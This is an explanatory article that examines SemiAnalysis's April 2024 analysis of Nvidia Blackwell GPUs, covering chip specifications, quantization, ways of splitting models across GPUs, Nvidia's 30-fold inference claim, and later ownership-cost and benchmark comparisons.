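# SemiAnalysis's April 2024 analysis of Nvidia Blackwell performance and cost of ownership

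## The report and its comparison of the chips

*Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* is a report on AI chips by Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm and newsletter. It appeared on 10 April 2024, about three weeks after Nvidia announced Blackwell, its new generation of data-center GPUs. Most companies train and run AI models on GPUs (graphics processing units). Nvidia had claimed that Blackwell would run large language models up to 30 times faster than Hopper, the previous generation. Patel and Nishball asked whether that was true and, more importantly for a buyer, how much more work Blackwell would do per dollar.

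Patel and Nishball put cost first because of what happened in the previous upgrade, from the A100 to the H100, the main Hopper chip. Nvidia's H100 page also advertises "up to 30X" faster inference (running a finished model for users), in that case over the A100. Yet they say the A100 was cheaper to own for inference. The H100's memory was not much faster, and its price was far above the A100's low in the third quarter of 2022.

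Nvidia's data sheets list a memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, of 2,039 GB/s for the 80 GB A100 and 3,350 GB/s for the H100, which is 64% more. Where memory is the bottleneck, an H100 that costs more than 1.64 times as much per hour produces more expensive output than an A100. The H100 still sold because the industry mostly needed it for training, where its faster arithmetic mattered more. Much of its price was profit. In *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024) put Nvidia's gross margin on the chip above 85%. Patel and Nishball expected a much smaller price rise for Blackwell.

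The free part of the report covers the chip specifications, the ways of splitting a model across many GPUs and the 30-fold claim. It stops under the heading "Actual Performance and TCO Improvements". According to the outline there, the paid part covers the gains from the H100 and H200 to each Blackwell version, for large and small models, in training and in inference, as well as the revenue, cost and profit per system for serving OpenAI's GPT-4.

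### Measures and hardware

Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the purchase cost of hardware, spread over its useful life, plus the cost of running it. Analysts usually give it in dollars per GPU-hour. Patel and Nishball think hardware has to stay useful for four to six years to make economic sense. Performance per TCO is the work done per dollar of that cost. For inference, it is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per dollar.

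A company that serves a model cares about two speeds. Throughput is the number of tokens processed per second per GPU, summed over all users, and it drives cost. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. Raising one tends to lower the other because of how inference works. In the first phase, prefill, the GPU processes the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, the GPU generates the output token by token and has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every step.

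A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. An H100 can read 70 GB about 48 times a second, so a lone user gets at most 48 tokens per second while most of the arithmetic units sit idle. A Blackwell GPU, with 8 TB/s of bandwidth, raises that limit to 114. If the operator batches many users together, they share each read of the weights. Throughput rises, but each step takes longer, so interactivity falls.

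A chip's arithmetic speed is measured in TFLOPS, trillions of floating-point operations per second, and depends on the number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. Halving the bits halves the memory traffic and, if the chip supports the format, roughly doubles the arithmetic speed. Converting numbers to fewer bits is called quantization.

FP4 is less precise than larger formats because it can represent only 16 values. Blackwell reduces the loss of precision by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. Tirumala and Wong (2024), two Nvidia engineers, reported in their presentation *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* that a 340-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 on a general-knowledge test both at 16 bits and at FP4. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, found a larger drop in quality. Perplexity, a measure of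 how badly a model predicts text, rose by 8% to 9% in two Mistral models with FP4 weights, compared with about 2% with FP8.

Nvidia sells Hopper mainly as the H100 and as the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed but more and faster memory. Eight of these GPUs usually sit in an HGX server, joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fast short-range connection. Each Blackwell GPU is a package of two large dies that software sees as one chip. Nvidia announced it in three versions:

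- The B100 runs at 700 W so that it can slide into existing H100 servers.
- The B200 runs at 1,000 W and needs a redesigned server.
- The GB200 joins two Blackwell GPUs to one of Nvidia's Grace processors. In the liquid-cooled GB200 NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors share one NVLink network.

An NVLink domain is the group of GPUs connected by NVLink, and it grows from 8 GPUs in an HGX server to 72 in the rack.

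| GPU | Power (W) | Dense FP16 speed (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 989 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 700 | 989 | 4.8 |
| B100 | 700 | 1,750 | up to 8.0 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2,250 | up to 8.0 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 1,200 | 2,500 | up to 8.0 |

Nvidia's data sheets list twice these FP16 speeds because they count a mode called sparsity, which skips half of the weights when they are zero in a fixed pattern. Dense figures leave sparsity out, and Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that no one uses it. The April 2024 figures for the GB200 still match Nvidia's current page, which lists 360,000 TFLOPS of FP16 with sparsity and 576 TB/s of bandwidth for the 72-GPU rack, or 2,500 dense TFLOPS and 8 TB/s per GPU.

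### Speed per watt and per unit of silicon

At FP16, the GB200's GPU is 153% faster than an H100 (2,500 versus 989 teraflops). Patel and Nishball then asked how much of this gain came from better design and how much from a larger chip that uses more power.

Patel, Xie and Tseng began with silicon area, a rough proxy for the logic's manufacturing cost. Blackwell has about 1,600 mm² of silicon, compared with about 800 mm² for Hopper. Nvidia doubled the area because it had no better manufacturing process available. They attribute this to problems with the first 3-nanometer process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, which left Blackwell on a refined version of Hopper's 4-nanometer process. The B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 on twice the area, a gain of 14% per square millimeter. The B100, also on twice the area, is only 1.77 times as fast as the H100, so its performance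 per square millimeter is about 12% lower, because Nvidia had to reduce its clock speeds to stay within 700 W.

At 2,500 TFLOPS and 1,200 W, the Blackwell chip provides 2.08 TFLOPS per watt, compared with 1.41 for the H100. SemiAnalysis called this 47% gain "hardly anything to write home about" without further quantization.

| Gain over H100 at dense FP16 | Per GPU | Per GPU watt | Per unit of silicon area |
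|---|---|---|---|
| B100 | +77% | +77% | −12% |
| B200 | +127% | +59% | +14% |
| GB200 | +153% | +47% | +26% |

The B100 has the lowest speed per unit of chip area but the highest per watt. The B200 uses 43% more power than the B100 and is 29% faster, and the GB200 uses 20% more power than the B200 and is 11% faster. Patel and Nishball found speed per dollar similarly unremarkable.

The per-watt figure counts only the GPU's power. *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (Smith, 2024) lists 2,700 W for a GB200 module, which contains two GPUs and one Grace processor. If half of that is assigned to each GPU, the per-watt gain over the H100 falls from 47% to 31%. This comparison understates the GB200's gain, however, because the H100's 700 W excludes the host processor it also needs.

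The per-area figure depends heavily on the choice of FP16. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper, 208 billion against 80 billion, so its FP16 speed per transistor fell slightly. Some of those transistors presumably went into features that an FP16 comparison doesn't measure, such as FP4 arithmetic and a hardware decompression engine. If each chip runs its fastest format, FP4 on the B200 and FP8 on the H100, the gain per unit of area is about 130%. Patel and Nishball allowed for this by attributing most of the improvement to more silicon and to quantization.

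### Arithmetic against memory

A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends its time waiting for data. To see whether Blackwell had shifted that balance, Patel and Nishball multiplied arithmetic speed by the number of bits in the format and divided by memory bandwidth. The multiplication makes formats comparable, since going from FP16 to FP8 doubles the speed and halves the bits. They found the ratio about the same as before for most formats, and inferred that most existing code should port and reach similar utilization, the share of peak speed a program achieves in practice. They expected utilization to be better than on Hopper once programmers had learned to optimize for the new chip.

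At FP16, an H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, a B200 can do 281, and a GB200 can do 313. The claim therefore holds against the H100. It is weaker against the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but much faster memory, so its ratio is only 206. A program that does just enough work per byte to keep an H200's arithmetic units busy would leave a GB200's waiting for data, because the GB200 needs about 50% more operations per byte.

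The forecast about porting code was half right. A balanced ratio means that old algorithms suit the new chip, but not that old programs run on it, and the fastest ones did not. The team behind PyTorch, a leading AI programming framework, reported that FlashAttention-3 did not work on Blackwell at all. FlashAttention-3 was the best Hopper code for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones. Nvidia had replaced the instructions that drive the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, and had added a separate memory for them. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran also note that the older data-movement instructions cannot reach this memory.

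Blackwell also has an internal imbalance that a ratio of arithmetic to main-memory bandwidth could not capture. According to *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), Blackwell doubles the speed of the tensor cores, but the on-chip shared memory and the units that compute exponentials lag behind. Attention requires many exponentials, and Zadouri and colleagues had to redesign the attention code because of this imbalance.

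Programmers who worked at a higher level had an easier time. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group that maintains a library for writing GPU code, found that Blackwell's new features fitted its existing abstractions "pretty well". Its matrix multiplication ran up to twice as fast on Blackwell as Nvidia's own library did on an H100. Programmers who only called Nvidia's libraries could leave most of the rewriting to Nvidia.

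The forecast of similar utilization came close. According to Nvidia, the rewritten attention code peaks at 1,605 TFLOPS on a B200, which is 71% of the maximum. Its predecessor reached about 740 TFLOPS, or 75%, on Hopper, according to Lambda's *FlashAttention-4 gives the NVIDIA Blackwell platform its most optimized attention kernel yet*. At least in this routine, utilization is no better on Blackwell, even after two years of work on the chip's new features.

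According to the data sheets, memory bandwidth grows by 139% from the H100 to Blackwell. It grew by 64% from the A100 to the H100, or by 115% if one starts from the early 40 GB A100, which Nvidia lists at 1,555 GB/s. Patel and Nishball were therefore wrong to write that it had grown more from the A100 to the H100 than it would with Blackwell.

The remark holds only if different chips are compared. The memory bandwidth gain from the H200 to Blackwell is 67%, which is less than the 115% gain from the 40 GB A100 to the H100 but slightly more than the 64% gain from the 80 GB A100. SemiAnalysis may have had the H200 in mind, since it was the newest Hopper chip. As written, though, the remark also conflicts with the report's opening complaint about the H100's "anemic memory bandwidth gains", which the figures do support.

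### Four-bit numbers on Hopper

Hopper has no FP4 arithmetic. It can store weights in 4 bits but must convert them to a larger format before multiplying. In their comparisons, Patel and Nishball still credited the H100 and H200 with their full FP8 speed when running FP4. They conceded that the conversion adds a slight overhead but argued that moving less data offsets it by saving power, which the chip can use for arithmetic. They gave no measurement of this in the free part of the text.

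*LiquidGEMM* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this. It compared matrix multiplication using 4-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic with multiplication using 8 bits throughout, on the H800, a Hopper chip. With existing 4-bit software, the two ran about equally fast for batches of up to 64, but the 4-bit version took nearly twice as long at batches of 128 and more. It was slower because the GPU's general-purpose cores, which convert the weights, could not keep up with the tensor cores. Blackwell avoids this problem for FP4 because its tensor cores apply the scale factors themselves (*Transforms for LLM Quantization*, 2026).

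Hu and colleagues wrote their own version, which converts four numbers with two instructions and overlaps that work with the multiplication. It ran 1.12 to 1.63 times as fast as the routines in Nvidia's inference library, including the 8-bit ones. The overhead was therefore substantial in ordinary software, but good engineering could hide it. These experiments used integers rather than FP4, which needs different conversion steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a Chinese language model, reports that the model's conversion from FP4 to FP8 loses no information, so accuracy, at least, is not an obstacle.

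The credit therefore looks generous to Hopper but defensible. An operator who ran into the slowdown could always store the weights in 8 bits and get the full FP8 speed. At large batch sizes, the existing software did not deliver both that speed and the memory savings of 4-bit weights.

Even with native FP4, the improvements in the chips fall far short of Nvidia's headline 30x gain. Each GPU in a GB200 does 10,000 dense TFLOPS at FP4, about five times the 1,979 that a Hopper chip does at FP8, and the largest increase in any specification discussed here. Patel and Nishball wrote "as much as 4x", which is a little low. Memory bandwidth grows 2.4-fold over the H100 and 1.7-fold over the H200, and the NVLink speed of each GPU doubles. These factors can't simply be multiplied together, because faster arithmetic does little for a step that is waiting on memory. Patel and Nishball concluded that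 no single specification improved by anywhere near 30 times, and they looked for the rest of the gain in quantization and in the way the GB200 rack joins its 72 GPUs.

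## How the report tested Nvidia's claim of a 30-fold gain

Nvidia made the claim when it announced Blackwell on 18 March 2024. A GB200 NVL72, Nvidia (2024) promised, would bring "up to a 30x performance increase" in language-model inference over the same number of H100s. Nvidia's technical launch post gives the conditions in small print:

- The model, GPT-MoE-1.8T, has 1.8 trillion parameters and is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.
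- Every request has 32,768 tokens of input and 1,024 tokens of output.
- The user gets the first token within 5 seconds and then one every 50 milliseconds, or 20 per second.
- Nvidia compares the rack, GPU for GPU, with nine HGX H100 servers that communicate over InfiniBand, a network for linking servers.

These were projections, and Nvidia's product page for the GB200 still gives the 30x figure with that caveat. In a later data sheet, Nvidia (2025) listed 3.5 output tokens per second per GPU for the H100 and 116 for the GB200, a ratio of 33. At 20 tokens per second per user, 72 H100s would serve about 13 people at once and the GB200 rack about 418.

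Nvidia had reasons for choosing this scenario. Huang stressed the trade-off between throughput and interactivity in his launch speech, transcribed in *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. A comparison of throughput alone would favor systems too slow for anyone to want to use. Nvidia's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* derives the 20 tokens per second from reading speed: people read five or six words per second, which the company converts to 15 to 18 tokens. It also notes that some recent models accept more than 128,000 tokens of input, so a prompt of 32,768 is long but well within their range.

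### A simplified model of GPT-4

To explain where such a large gain could come from, Patel and Nishball first worked through a simplified model of decoding, with one formula:

*speed per user = memory bandwidth ÷ weights read per token*

The report applied its test to GPT-4, using SemiAnalysis's own figures from Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. By these figures, GPT-4 has 120 layers, 55 billion attention parameters (used by every token) and 16 experts of 111 billion parameters each. The total is 1,831 billion parameters, which take up 1,831 GB at 8 bits each.

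OpenAI has not confirmed any of this. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) still lists GPT-4's size as a public estimate. The uncertainty matters little for testing Nvidia's claim, because Nvidia's benchmark model has the same total size and number of experts as those reported for GPT-4.

The example uses 100 users and 16 GPUs with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth each. It assumes that the GPUs read all the weights at every step, even though, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), each token uses only two experts. The assumption is sound with 100 users because, if all experts are equally likely to be used, the chance that a given expert goes unused in a step is less than two in a million. With a single user, the GPUs would read only 277 GB per step, and the limits would be much higher.

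The weights don't fit on one GPU, and there are several ways to divide them:

- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers. A token visits the GPUs one after another, so it takes as long as it would on a single imaginary GPU with room for the whole model. The model now fits, but the user gets no extra speed.
- **Tensor parallelism** gives each GPU a slice of every layer. All 16 work on the same layer at once and pool their bandwidth, which makes the user's tokens arrive 16 times as fast. In return, the GPUs have to combine their partial results several times per layer.
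- **Expert parallelism** gives each GPU one expert and its own copy of the attention weights. The copies mean that each GPU reads 166 GB per step, compared with 114 GB under tensor parallelism.
- **A two-by-eight mix** makes eight pairs of GPUs. Each pair shares two experts and one copy of the attention weights, which reduces the duplication.

| Split across 16 GPUs | Weights per GPU (GB) | Total memory for weights (GB) | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second per user |
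|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 114 | 1,831 | 16 × 14.3 = 229 | 4.4 |
| Tensor | 114 | 1,831 | 14.3 | 69.9 |
| Expert | 166 | 2,656 | 20.8 | 48.2 |
| Two-by-eight mix | 139 | 2,216 | 17.3 | 57.8 |

An operator can also copy the whole system, which is called data parallelism, and the copies never need to communicate. Adding a second set of 16 GPUs doubles the throughput if the number of users also doubles, from 100 to 200. It doesn't make any user's answer faster, so the extra GPUs are wasted if there are still only 100 users.

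Patel and Nishball also say that tensor parallelism has 16 times the pipeline's total throughput in this example. That is true only if a single batch of 100 users moves through the pipeline while 15 of the GPUs sit idle. With 16 batches in the pipeline at once, one of them finishes a token every 14.3 milliseconds, and total throughput is the same for both methods. Patel and Nishball add that in practice pipelines have higher throughput than tensor parallelism because they communicate less.

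The simplified model leaves out communication, prefill and the key-value cache. The cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, and the GPUs read it again for each new token. Unlike the weights, it grows with every user. Patel and Singh calculate that one conversation of 128,000 tokens with Llama 3 70B, an open model, needs 42.9 GB of cache, or about 11 GB at the length used in Nvidia's test. A hundred conversations of that shorter length would take up more than seven times as much memory as the model's weights. No one outside OpenAI can do this calculation for GPT-4, because the cache's size depends on design details that OpenAI keeps secret.

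Leaving out communication overstates the speed of tensor parallelism most. How much it overstates the speed of expert parallelism is less clear. Patel and Nishball expect significantly less overhead from communication in that case, while Nvidia warns of heavy traffic, since each token has to travel to its experts and back. Either way, the formula gives an upper limit on speed. SemiAnalysis still uses it that way in *InferenceX Articles*, where it gives a limit of 3,047 tokens per second for a single user of a newer model on eight B200s.

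### Why the NVLink domain matters

The more GPUs have to communicate, the more it matters which of them can reach each other quickly. Inside the GB200 rack, each GPU can send 900 GB/s to the others over NVLink. The InfiniBand or Ethernet links between servers carried 50 GB/s per GPU at the time, one eighteenth as much. Those links also have longer delays, because a message passes through a network card, a network switch and often optical components, while an NVLink message passes only through an NVLink switch and short copper cables. At 20 tokens per second, a model with 120 layers has about 0.4 milliseconds for each layer, including every exchange between GPUs, so small delays add up.

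The eight-GPU domain of an HGX server allows only four practical combinations of tensor and expert parallelism, while the rack's 72-GPU domain allows many more. Including pipelines and copies, Nvidia counts 73 ways of dividing its 1.8-trillion-parameter model among 64 GPUs, and some are far better than others. In a later test on GB200 racks, Nvidia got up to 1.8 times the throughput per GPU by spreading experts over 32 GPUs instead of eight.

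Patel and Nishball then simulated GPT-4 on H200s in FP8, using a simulator that SemiAnalysis had been building for a year and a half and that includes the cache, prefill and communication. Throughput fell gradually as they raised interactivity, until tensor parallelism had to spread beyond one eight-GPU server. At that point, raising interactivity from about 6.3 to about 6.5 tokens per second per user cut throughput per GPU by 23%. Throughput dropped again past 16 GPUs and past 32.

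Nvidia's requirement of 20 tokens per second is well beyond the first of these drops. It is hard for Hopper to meet even under the simplified formula, which ignores every overhead. At 8 bits, eight H200s can read GPT-4's weights at most 21 times per second, and eight H100s fewer than 15 times. An operator with H100s therefore can't reach 20 tokens per second for a large batch without splitting layers across servers. H200s could reach it in theory, but the cache and communication would use up the margin. The 72 GPUs of a GB200 rack can read the weights about 315 times per second at 8 bits and 629 times at 4 bits.

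### From 30-fold to under 8-fold

Nvidia's chart compared the H200 running in FP8 with the GB200 running in FP4. Patel and Nishball first removed this difference in number format in their simulator, and the gain fell from 30-fold to about 18-fold.

The difference that SemiAnalysis called unfair is only partly so. Buyers do get the speed of Blackwell's FP4 arithmetic. But Nvidia's comparison also left out the benefit Hopper would get from storing weights in 4 bits. With 4-bit weights, the whole model would fit into one H200 server, and the limit on reading it would rise from 21 to 42 times per second. A single server could then plausibly reach 20 tokens per second without sending anything over InfiniBand.

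Patel and Nishball also accused Nvidia of handicapping the B200 by showing it in FP8, although it supports FP4. This complaint is weaker, because Huang told his audience that the chart's B200 line showed how Blackwell would have performed if Nvidia had only made Hopper bigger. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Coverage New CPUs GPUs and More* (2024) described the line the same way. Huang used it to separate the effect of more silicon from the effects of FP4 and NVLink, though anyone who took it for a forecast of the B200's performance would have been misled.

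Patel and Nishball give the H200 as the baseline for the 30-fold gain, but in Nvidia's press release, launch post and data sheet the baseline is the H100, which has 30% less memory bandwidth. If Nvidia's projection used the H100 and the simulation used the H200, part of the drop from 30 to 18 comes from the H200 being a better chip rather than from the number format.

Patel and Nishball also object to how Nvidia split the model across GPUs. They say its chart used 64-way tensor parallelism for the H200, which they call the worst possible choice. Each server holds eight GPUs, so each GPU has to communicate with 56 of its 63 partners over a slow link. Nvidia's own figures support their general point. On 64 GPUs, a mix of four-way tensor, expert and pipeline parallelism delivers three times the throughput of pure tensor parallelism, with no loss of interactivity. Nvidia assumed GPUs with 192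 GB of memory, as Blackwell has. The penalty for pure tensor parallelism is probably larger on Hopper because its NVLink domains are small.

Nvidia has a possible defense. Huang said software had searched the ways of splitting the model and kept the best result at each level of interactivity. If Nvidia produced the Hopper curve this way, 64-way tensor parallelism would appear on it only where nothing else was fast enough. Patel and Nishball do not separately estimate how much this choice contributed to the 30-fold figure.

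SemiAnalysis considered the long prompt and the 5-second limit the most important factor after the number format. Prefill, the processing of the prompt, is limited by arithmetic speed, where Hopper is furthest behind Blackwell. If each token uses 277 billion parameters, with one multiplication and one addition for each, a prompt of 32,768 tokens takes about 18,000 trillion operations. One Hopper GPU would need 9.2 seconds for this at its full FP8 speed, and one GB200 GPU would need 1.8 seconds at its full FP4 speed. If many users sent their prompts at the same moment, 72 Hopper GPUs could finish at most 39 of them within 5 seconds, and fewer in practice because no program reaches full speed.

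The limit therefore rules out large batches on Hopper, which keeps its throughput low. Nvidia's projection of about 13 simultaneous users on 72 H100s fits this explanation. Real systems can reduce the limit's effect by admitting prompts one at a time and processing them in chunks between decoding steps. Nvidia recommends both techniques, but Patel and Nishball don't mention whether their simulator includes them.

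SemiAnalysis then reversed the proportions, to 512 tokens of input and about 2,000 of output, and kept the 5-second limit and the 20 tokens per second. A 512-token prompt needs only 0.14 seconds of one Hopper GPU's time, so the limit hardly constrains the batch. The gain fell to less than 8-fold.

The figures of 30 and 8 describe different workloads. Nvidia's scenario has 32 tokens of input for each token of output, which is close to asking for a summary of a long contract. The alternative has about four tokens of output for each token of input, which is close to asking a chatbot to write an essay. Patel and Nishball conceded that Nvidia's scenario was realistic and achievable, apart from the number formats, but objected that it did not represent the market. They admitted that they didn't know what ratio large services see. They also thought that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over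 many steps, might need even more input per token of output than Nvidia had assumed, which would make their own lower estimate the less representative one.

### What outsiders can check

A reader can reproduce all four of the simplified model's printed speeds with a calculator. The simulation can't be rerun, because the free part of the text gives no equations for communication, no batch sizes and no assumption about GPT-4's key-value cache. Without these, a reader also can't see which inputs affect the results most. The direction of each effect follows from the specifications, but readers have to trust SemiAnalysis for the 23%, 18-fold and under 8-fold figures. It's also unclear whether the 18-fold figure comes from moving the H200 to FP4 or the GB200 to FP8. If the H200 was moved to FP4, the figure also depends on Patel and Nishball's generous assumption about Hopper's speed with 4-bit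 weights.

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) shows what a more open version of SemiAnalysis's simulation could look like. It models the same trade-off between cost and speed, with limits on arithmetic, memory, network bandwidth and delay. Like SemiAnalysis's simulator, it searches over batch sizes and ways of splitting the language model. It also tests its predictions against the speeds of commercial services.

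Nvidia also disclosed little about how it arrived at the 30-fold figure. A reader asked on Nvidia's developer forum which kind of parallelism and what batch size it had used, but no one answered in the thread. In June 2024 the company named the parallelism split it had used for Blackwell, but not the one for Hopper. Nvidia later measured a 15-fold gain over the H200, but that was on a different model, DeepSeek-R1, so it does not settle whether the 30-fold claim was accurate.

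The explanation can be checked against Nvidia's data sheet, which projects 58 tokens per second per GPU for an ordinary eight-GPU B200 server on the same test. That is about 17 times the H100's 3.5 and half of the GB200's 116. The 72-GPU GB200 rack therefore only doubles the B200 server's speed per GPU, partly because its chips are slightly faster. The B200 server's 1.4 TB of memory can hold the model at 4 bits but not at 8, whereas eight H100s have 640 GB and can't hold it in either format. By Nvidia's own projection, then, a server could get most of the gain without the rack if its chips supported FP4 and it had enough memory to keep the whole model inside one NVLink domain.

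## What Blackwell costs to own and what inference tests measured

Patel and Nishball expected Blackwell to do more work per dollar, partly because Nvidia could not raise prices as steeply as it had with the H100. Buyers already owned many H100s and H200s, and they could also choose chips from AMD, Intel or the cloud companies. Patel and Nishball called Nvidia's pricing "very aggressive, perhaps even benevolent", but the free part of the report gives no dollar amounts.

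### Prices and ownership costs

Dollar amounts followed in August 2025. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put an eight-GPU H100 server at about $190,000 and a GB200 rack at $3.1 million for a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centers. Networking, storage and other items bring the totals to $250,000 per server and $3.9 million per rack. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, a page on the firm's free benchmark site, gives newer estimates of hourly cost using July 2026 prices.

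| Cost per GPU | H100 | GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server or rack alone | $23,750 | $43,056 | 1.81 |
| With networking, storage and other items | $31,250 | $54,167 | 1.73 |
| Ownership per hour (July 2026) | $1.17 | $1.86 | 1.59 |

The ratio shrinks in the second row because networking, storage and other items cost only about 1.5 times as much per GPU for the GB200 as for the H100. It shrinks again in the third, which includes running costs, because the GB200 costs only a little more to run. Patel and Nishball had already put the GB200's TCO at about 1.6 times the H100's in 2025, so a GB200 has to be at least 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to be the cheaper choice. A B200 costs $1.73 per hour, or 1.48 times as much as an H100, and an H200 costs $1.22.

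It is harder to tell whether Blackwell's price rose far less than the H100's had. If the A100 was cheaper for memory-bound inference, an H100 cost more than 1.64 times as much per hour as an A100. Blackwell's increase of 1.6 times is just below that minimum, but the H100's actual increase could have been much larger. The figures do support the conclusion that mattered to buyers, that Blackwell generates tokens more cheaply. A GB200 reads its memory 2.4 times as fast as an H100 for 1.6 times the cost, so even a workload that benefits only from bandwidth gets about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar.

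Two other details suggest gentler pricing. The price of an H100 server had fallen somewhat in the 18 months before August 2025, so Blackwell's increase over the H100's earlier price was smaller than it appears in the table. SemiAnalysis also put Nvidia's gross margin at 75% in 2026, meaning a price of four times the cost of goods, compared with more than 85% for the H100 chip in March 2024. The two margins may not cover exactly the same products.

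Renters pay a larger premium than owners. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, puts the B200's hourly rate at roughly twice the H100's. *The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of inference energy efficiency, assumes the same ratio for the B200 and 2.5 times the H100's rate for the GB200. At those rates, renters save money only if Blackwell is more than 2 to 2.5 times as fast as the H100.

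### How long the chips stay useful

The hourly cost depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts. The GB200's $54,167 comes to $1.55 per hour over four years of continuous use and $1.03 over six. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) assume four years in *InferenceMAX™*, the lower end of the range in the April 2024 report. They also estimate that electricity and data-center rent usually make up less than 20% of total cost of ownership, so two extra years of use would lower the hourly cost more than free electricity would.

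Hopper is the best available test of the assumption. Companies began to deploy H100s in large numbers in the first half of 2023, so the oldest are about three and a half years old in December 2026. They have not yet reached four years, but they were still earning money in their third. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) calculated that an operator with H200s could earn a gross margin of up to 83% on input tokens and 45% on output tokens at the prices that Crusoe, a cloud company, charged for DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. The calculation ignores idle time and breakdowns, and it assumes that Crusoe used H200s or something better.

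A four-year useful life therefore looks like a safe assumption for Hopper, but six years is still a guess. An operator who has already bought a chip can run it profitably as long as customers pay more than its running costs, even if a newer chip is far cheaper per token. This depends on demand staying ahead of the supply of new chips.

Blackwell now faces the same competition from Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, put Rubin's ownership cost at $3.57 per GPU-hour, nearly twice the GB200's. They still found Rubin's tokens about 1.5 times cheaper than the GB200's at up to 100 tokens per second per user and three times cheaper at 200. The token results came from the cloud company CoreWeave's tests on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

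### The rack against the eight-GPU server

The April 2024 report's cost comparison is available only to paying readers. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), published four months later, is the closest public equivalent. Patel, Chu and Nishball expected GB200 racks to give hyperscalers the best performance for the total cost of ownership when running inference on models with more than 2 trillion parameters. They preferred HGX servers for small models, because these fit inside one eight-GPU NVLink domain and gain little from a larger one.

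SemiAnalysis could test this ranking once it had the hardware. Its benchmark, first called InferenceMAX and later InferenceX, began with three open models:

- Llama 3.3 70B, in which every token uses all 70 billion parameters.
- gpt-oss 120B, a small mixture of experts from OpenAI.
- DeepSeek-R1, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. Chen and colleagues consider it the closest open match to OpenAI's large models.

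Each of these models runs with 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens to represent chat, 1,024 input and 8,192 output for reasoning, and 8,192 input and 1,024 output for summarizing. The inputs are random text so that no system can save work by reusing an earlier prompt. The benchmark varies the number of simultaneous requests and records throughput at each level of interactivity.

In an October 2025 test at FP8 and about 35 tokens per second per user, the GB200 rack produced DeepSeek-R1's tokens at a quarter of the cost of any other system. With FP4 and long prompts, the rack was cheapest up to about 90 tokens per second, and the B200 was cheaper above that. The comparison favored the rack because each eight-GPU server ran alone, while the rack used disaggregated serving, which runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs, and spread the model's experts over many GPUs.

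Four months later, SemiAnalysis had extended both techniques to its tests of Nvidia's server GPUs. At 60 tokens per second per user, a GB200 still produced almost three times as many DeepSeek-R1 tokens as a B200, or about 2.7 times as many per dollar at the July 2026 costs. At 130 tokens per second per user, the GB200 had almost no throughput advantage and cost more per token. Patel and colleagues explain that batches at such speeds are small enough to fit within one server's NVLink domain.

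Speed therefore mattered at least as much as model size. The rack had an advantage on a model only a third as large as the 2024 threshold, and also on a much smaller one, gpt-oss 120B. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs GB200 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* shows that, with long prompts and FP4, the GB200 is cheaper than the B200 at 155, 243 and 330 tokens per second per user. At 155, the GB200 costs $0.015 per million tokens and the B200 costs $0.021.

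The old ranking may still hold for small models that are not mixtures of experts. *The 1/W Law* calculates that the B200 produces about 16% more tokens per dollar than the GB200 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but this figure relies on assumed prices and was not measured in a test.

SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, a later addition to the benchmark whose 1.6 trillion parameters put it close to the 2-trillion threshold. With 8,192 tokens of input, 1,024 of output and 200 tokens per second per user, the GB200 rack costs 2.75 times as much per token as the B200.

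In 2024, Patel and Nishball were less sure about agents than about any other workload. SemiAnalysis now tests agents by replaying real coding sessions, in which the context grows with every turn and the system reads most of it from a cache. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB200 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* puts the cost per million tokens at $0.043 for the GB200 and $0.061 for the B200 when each user gets 75 tokens per second. At 110 tokens per second, the GB200 costs more, at $0.136 against $0.083 for the B200.

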